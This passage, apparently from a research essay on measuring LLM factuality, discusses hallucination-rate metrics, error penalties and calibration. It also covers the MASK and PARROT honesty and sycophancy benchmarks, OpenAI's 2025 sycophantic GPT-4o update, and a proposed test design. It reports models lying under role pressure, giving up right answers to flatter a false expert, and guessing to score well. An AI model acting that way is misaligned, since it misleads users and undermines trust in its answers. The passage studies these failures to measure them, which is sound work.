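|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 20 | 37% | 6% | about 86% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55% | 33 | 22% | 23% | about 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 43 | 24% | 9% | about 73% |

The hallucination rate in the last column is the number of wrong answers divided by all replies that were not right. Zhou and colleagues used almost the same ratio in *Nature*, with the same flaw. Fable 5.1 gave about as many wrong answers as Gemini and 12 points more right ones, yet its hallucination rate is much higher because it declined few of the questions it could not answer. Reading the rate as the chance that an answer is wrong would be badly misleading, since Fable 5.1 is wrong roughly a quarter of the time when it answers.

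The rate can also make a weak model look good. The lowest rate in September, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. It must have declined almost every question it did not get right, which is useful behaviour but does not show how much the model knows.

Artificial Analysis has since labelled the benchmark version 1.1, so scores from different months may not be strictly comparable. The leaderboard also ranks finished products, so it cannot show whether tuning made any of them guess.

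### Is any penalty a value judgment?

A critic can object that a penalty of 1 is arbitrary, because the harm of an error depends on the question and who asks it. A made-up meaning for an acronym does little damage, but a wrong load limit for a lift could kill someone.

Kalai and colleagues accept that their thresholds are somewhat arbitrary but argue that stating them still makes the grading fair. When the penalty for errors is hidden, a model that often declines to answer and one that usually guesses will each win under some penalties, and only a model that is always right can be best under all of them. Stating the penalty in the question lets one model be best throughout, by guessing when errors carry no penalty and declining to guess when the penalty is high.

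Ranking by accuracy is a value judgment too, because it treats a false answer as no worse than an admission of ignorance. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Any penalty above zero for wrong answers produces that ordering, and for some pairs of models, the same model ranks higher at almost any such penalty. GPT-5-thinking-mini beats o4-mini at any penalty above about 0.04, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview beats GPT-5.5 at any penalty above about 0.13.

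The objection is stronger for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 leads when errors carry no penalty, and Astra leads by a point when the penalty is 1, so their order changes at some penalty in between. A developer of a trivia game and a developer of a medical assistant could reasonably prefer different models. Publishing the numbers of right, wrong and declined answers would let each apply their own penalty.

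Open rubrics test whether a model can follow a stated rule, but people who ask a chatbot about a medicine do not usually say how harmful a wrong answer would be. A model could adjust perfectly to written penalties and still guess whenever a question has none. Some models do not adjust even to a written rule, as Terven and colleagues found with their trained models. A test should therefore include each question both with and without a stated penalty.

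Counting three kinds of answer also leaves out degrees. An answer that is one year off counts the same as one that names the wrong century, and a hedged answer has no clear place. To cover confidence, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense propose that leaderboards add a column for calibration. Since a model can have a perfect expected calibration error without ever varying its confidence, they also point to the Brier score, which is the average of

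(confidence − result)²

where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Suppose two models each get 60 of 100 answers right. One reports 60% confidence every time. The other reports 90% on 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 30% on the other 50, of which 15 are right. Both have a calibration error of zero, but their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.15.

### Accuracy and honesty under pressure

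Neither an accuracy score nor a penalty for errors can detect when a model gives a wrong answer even though it can produce the right one. MASK, a benchmark that Ren and colleagues introduced in 2025, tries to measure a model's beliefs separately from its statements. It first uses neutral questions to establish what the model believes. It then gives the model a reason to answer differently, such as a role that requires defending a company. A reply counts as a lie if it contradicts the model's own neutral answers, whether or not those answers were correct.

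Wang and colleagues drew the same distinction between honesty and accuracy when they trained Claude models to be honest. Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest, so an accuracy ranking would not have shown the lack of progress on honesty.

*PARROT*, by Çelebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni, tests how models respond to pressure from a user who claims expertise. The researchers put 1,302 multiple-choice questions from 13 subjects to 22 models, first plainly and then with a confident false claim. On medical questions, for instance, the user posed as an experienced physician and endorsed a wrong option. The researchers sorted each pair of answers into one of eight outcomes. The table shows how many questions had each outcome for three of the models.

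| Outcome | First answer | Answer after the false claim | GPT-4 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust correct | Right | Right | 238 | 756 | 1,191 |
| Sycophantic compliance | Right | The claimed answer | 698 | 57 | 7 |
| Eroded correctness | Right | Another wrong answer | 3 | 30 | 3 |
| Reinforced error | The claimed answer | The same answer | 125 | 135 | 35 |
| Convergent error | Another wrong answer | The claimed answer | 222 | 48 | 5 |
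| Stubborn error | Another wrong answer | The same wrong answer | 15 | 91 | 45 |
| Confused drift | Wrong | A different wrong answer, not the claimed one | 0 | 146 | 2 |
| Self-correction | Wrong | Right | 1 | 39 | 14 |

The split between stubborn error and confused drift looks unreliable. For GPT-4o-mini, the outcomes in which the answer changes total 320 questions, but the paper also reports that only 14.1% of the model's answers changed, or about 184. The other counts closely match the paper's accuracy figures.

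*PARROT* ranks models by follow rate, the share of all questions on which the second answer matches the false claim. This includes reinforced errors, where the model had chosen that answer before anyone suggested it. The researchers picked the false option at random from three, so it will match about a third of a model's existing errors by chance. A less accurate model therefore gets a higher follow rate even if it ignores the user. Dividing sycophantic compliance by the number of initially correct answers gives a better measure of resistance.

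| Model | Follow rate | Right answers given up for the claimed one | Matches that the model had already chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.6% | 0.6% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.8% | 6.3% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.2% | 12.3% | 26% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 18.4% | 6.8% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 44.0% | 36.8% | 13% |
| GPT-4 | 80.3% | 74.3% | 12% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash gave up right answers almost twice as often as GPT-4o-mini, even though its follow rate was slightly better. GPT-4o-mini was about as resistant as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which has a much better follow rate mainly because it made fewer initial errors.

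The paper's "robust correct" percentages also need careful reading. It reports 82% for GPT-4o-mini, but this is the share of answers that did not match the false claim. According to the counts, the model was right both times on only 58% of the questions.

The differences between weak and strong models are too large for such corrections to remove. GPT-4 switched away from three-quarters of its right answers, and the probability it assigned to the claimed answer rose by an average of 0.69, compared with 0.02 for GPT-4.1. On 100 harder questions that required written answers, which a second language model judged, the follow rate was 63% for GPT-4 and 14% for GPT-5, so the newer model's resistance extended beyond multiple-choice questions.

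Çelebi and colleagues also compared base and tuned versions of two small Qwen3.5 models. In the model with 0.8 billion parameters, tuning raised accuracy on plain questions by 3 points and lowered the follow rate by 13 points. In the model with 2 billion, accuracy rose by 11 points and the follow rate fell by 27. These results are evidence against the view that tuning always makes models more sycophantic, and they are more favourable to tuning than De Marez and colleagues' results for models of this size. But the comparison covers one model family and only the start and end of training, so it cannot show which stage helped. As in similar comparisons, part of the gain may come from the tuned models being better at using the required answer format.

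The eight outcomes still leave out valid corrections, because the expert in *PARROT* is always wrong. They also leave out retreats to "I don't know", because the models have to choose an option.

### An update that passed its tests

Missing tests can also mislead a developer. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's checks:

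- Offline tests, which score a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good.
- In an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and others the old one, users seemed to like the update.
- Some expert testers thought that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy.
- The company had no test for sycophancy among those it ran before a release.

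OpenAI weighed the good scores against the testers' doubts and released the update. By Sunday, April 27, it could see the problem. It changed the system prompt that night, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about a day.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy, and that user ratings probably made the problem worse because they can favour agreeable replies. This helps explain why the A/B test did not reveal the problem. OpenAI trained the model partly to win users' approval, which the test also measured, so a more flattering model could do better on both.

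The case concerns praise and emotional validation. OpenAI's account gives no figures for factual questions, so we can't tell from it whether the update made ChatGPT less accurate or more likely to abandon a correct answer. But the case shows that good average scores on existing tests cannot reveal a fault that none of the tests measures. OpenAI later said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let problems such as hallucination and deception block a release.

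An average can hide a fault even when a test for it exists. In 2026, Anthropic used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy in conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. According to a passage that the software developer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, the classifier found sycophancy in 9% of all these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. These are not factual questions, but a flip rate averaged over easy and difficult subjects could hide a fault in the same way.

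### A test that could settle the question

No experiment so far combines matched versions of a model, factuality-oriented training, abstentions, pressure in both directions and rewording. Researchers could build one from existing methods.

Researchers would start with a base model and make three tuned versions. One would have only SFT. The other two would start from that SFT version and add either general preference training or factuality-oriented training, such as reinforcement learning with TruthRL's three-way reward. Because these two share a starting point, a difference between them would come from the final training stage. The researchers would need to repeat this with several model families and sizes, since tuning helped some of De Marez and colleagues' models and harmed others.

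Each version needs a prompt that suits it. The base model would get solved examples, including some with the answer "I don't know", because otherwise it would learn from them never to decline. The tuned versions would get their chat templates. The researchers should choose the prompts using a separate set of questions, then run a smaller test with the formats swapped to see how much of any difference between versions comes from the format.

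To find suitable questions, they would ask every version each candidate question 20 times, in several wordings, and keep three sets:

- questions that all versions know, with at least 18 right answers out of 20 from each;
- questions that none of them knows, with no right answer from any version;
- questions in between, which at least one version sometimes gets right.

The first set shows whether a model declines questions it could answer, and the second shows whether it guesses when it has no relevant knowledge. The third leaves the most room for a model to improve how it uses partial knowledge. A question can enter a set by luck, so the main test should use new replies rather than the ones used to select the questions.

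The versions would then face the same questions under four conditions:

- Neutral: the question alone.
- Reworded: the same question in five other wordings.
- False pressure: the model gives or receives a right answer, and the user insists on a wrong one.
- Valid correction: the conversation contains a wrong answer, and the user gives the right one.

Testing whether a model accepts a valid correction requires a wrong answer to correct, and a model seldom gives one on questions it knows. Researchers can insert a wrong answer in the model's turn, as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did in their work on ownership. They should then also insert the right answers for the false-pressure condition, in which the user disputes a right answer, and keep the user's wording and claimed expertise the same in both conditions, so that the only difference is who is right.

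The number of distinct questions matters more than the number of replies. If two versions each flip on about 20% of n independent questions, the 95% margin of error for the difference between them is roughly

1.96 × √(2 × 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ n)

De Marez and colleagues' main comparison uses 87 questions, which gives a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. With 1,000 questions, the margin is about 3.5 points. Testing both versions on the same questions usually narrows it, but asking 87 questions in ten wordings does not produce 870 independent questions. Each set would therefore need about 1,000 questions to detect a 5-point difference reliably enough to be useful.

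The researchers would record right, wrong and declined answers in every condition, and use agreement between repeated replies as the measure of confidence. Three explanations for a change after tuning predict different results:

| Measurement | Better truth tracking | Only more caution | Only more confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions all versions know | Answers stay right | More needless "I don't know" | Answers stay right |
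| Questions no version knows | More "I don't know", fewer errors | More "I don't know", fewer errors | Less "I don't know", more errors |
| Share right when the versions answer equally many questions | Rises | Stays the same | Stays the same or falls |
| False pressure | Fewer right answers lost | Fewer false answers, but more retreats to "I don't know" | Fewer right answers lost |
| Valid corrections | Accepted at least as often | Often answered with "I don't know" | Accepted less often |
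| Rewording | More answers right in every wording | More questions declined in every wording | More answers the same in every wording, whether right or wrong |

Several rows cannot separate the explanations on their own. Errors on questions that no version can answer correctly may fall because the model is more cautious or because it tracks truth better. Greater confidence can reduce flips just as better tracking can, because a larger truth margin protects an answer even if the model is no less sensitive to manipulation. Valid corrections help distinguish confidence from better tracking, since a more confident model also holds on to its wrong answers.

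Caution is easiest to identify when all versions answer the same number of questions. The researchers would rank each version's answers by confidence and remove the least confident until the numbers matched. For the invented models at the start, they would remove 330 of model A's 980 answers. If A then has 480 right and 170 wrong, B's advantage was only a higher threshold for answering. If A has 400 right and 250 wrong, B has more knowledge or makes better use of what it has. The repeated answers to the middle set can help distinguish more knowledge from better use, because they show whether the starting model could already produce the answers that the trained model gives reliably.

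A real model will probably show a mixture. Factuality-oriented training might improve answers to plain questions but leave the model just as likely to abandon them when a user argues against them. General preference training might make answers more consistent across wordings but make the model less likely to accept a correction. The researchers should therefore publish the counts for each condition and set of questions, because a single combined score would again let a gain on one hide a loss on another.
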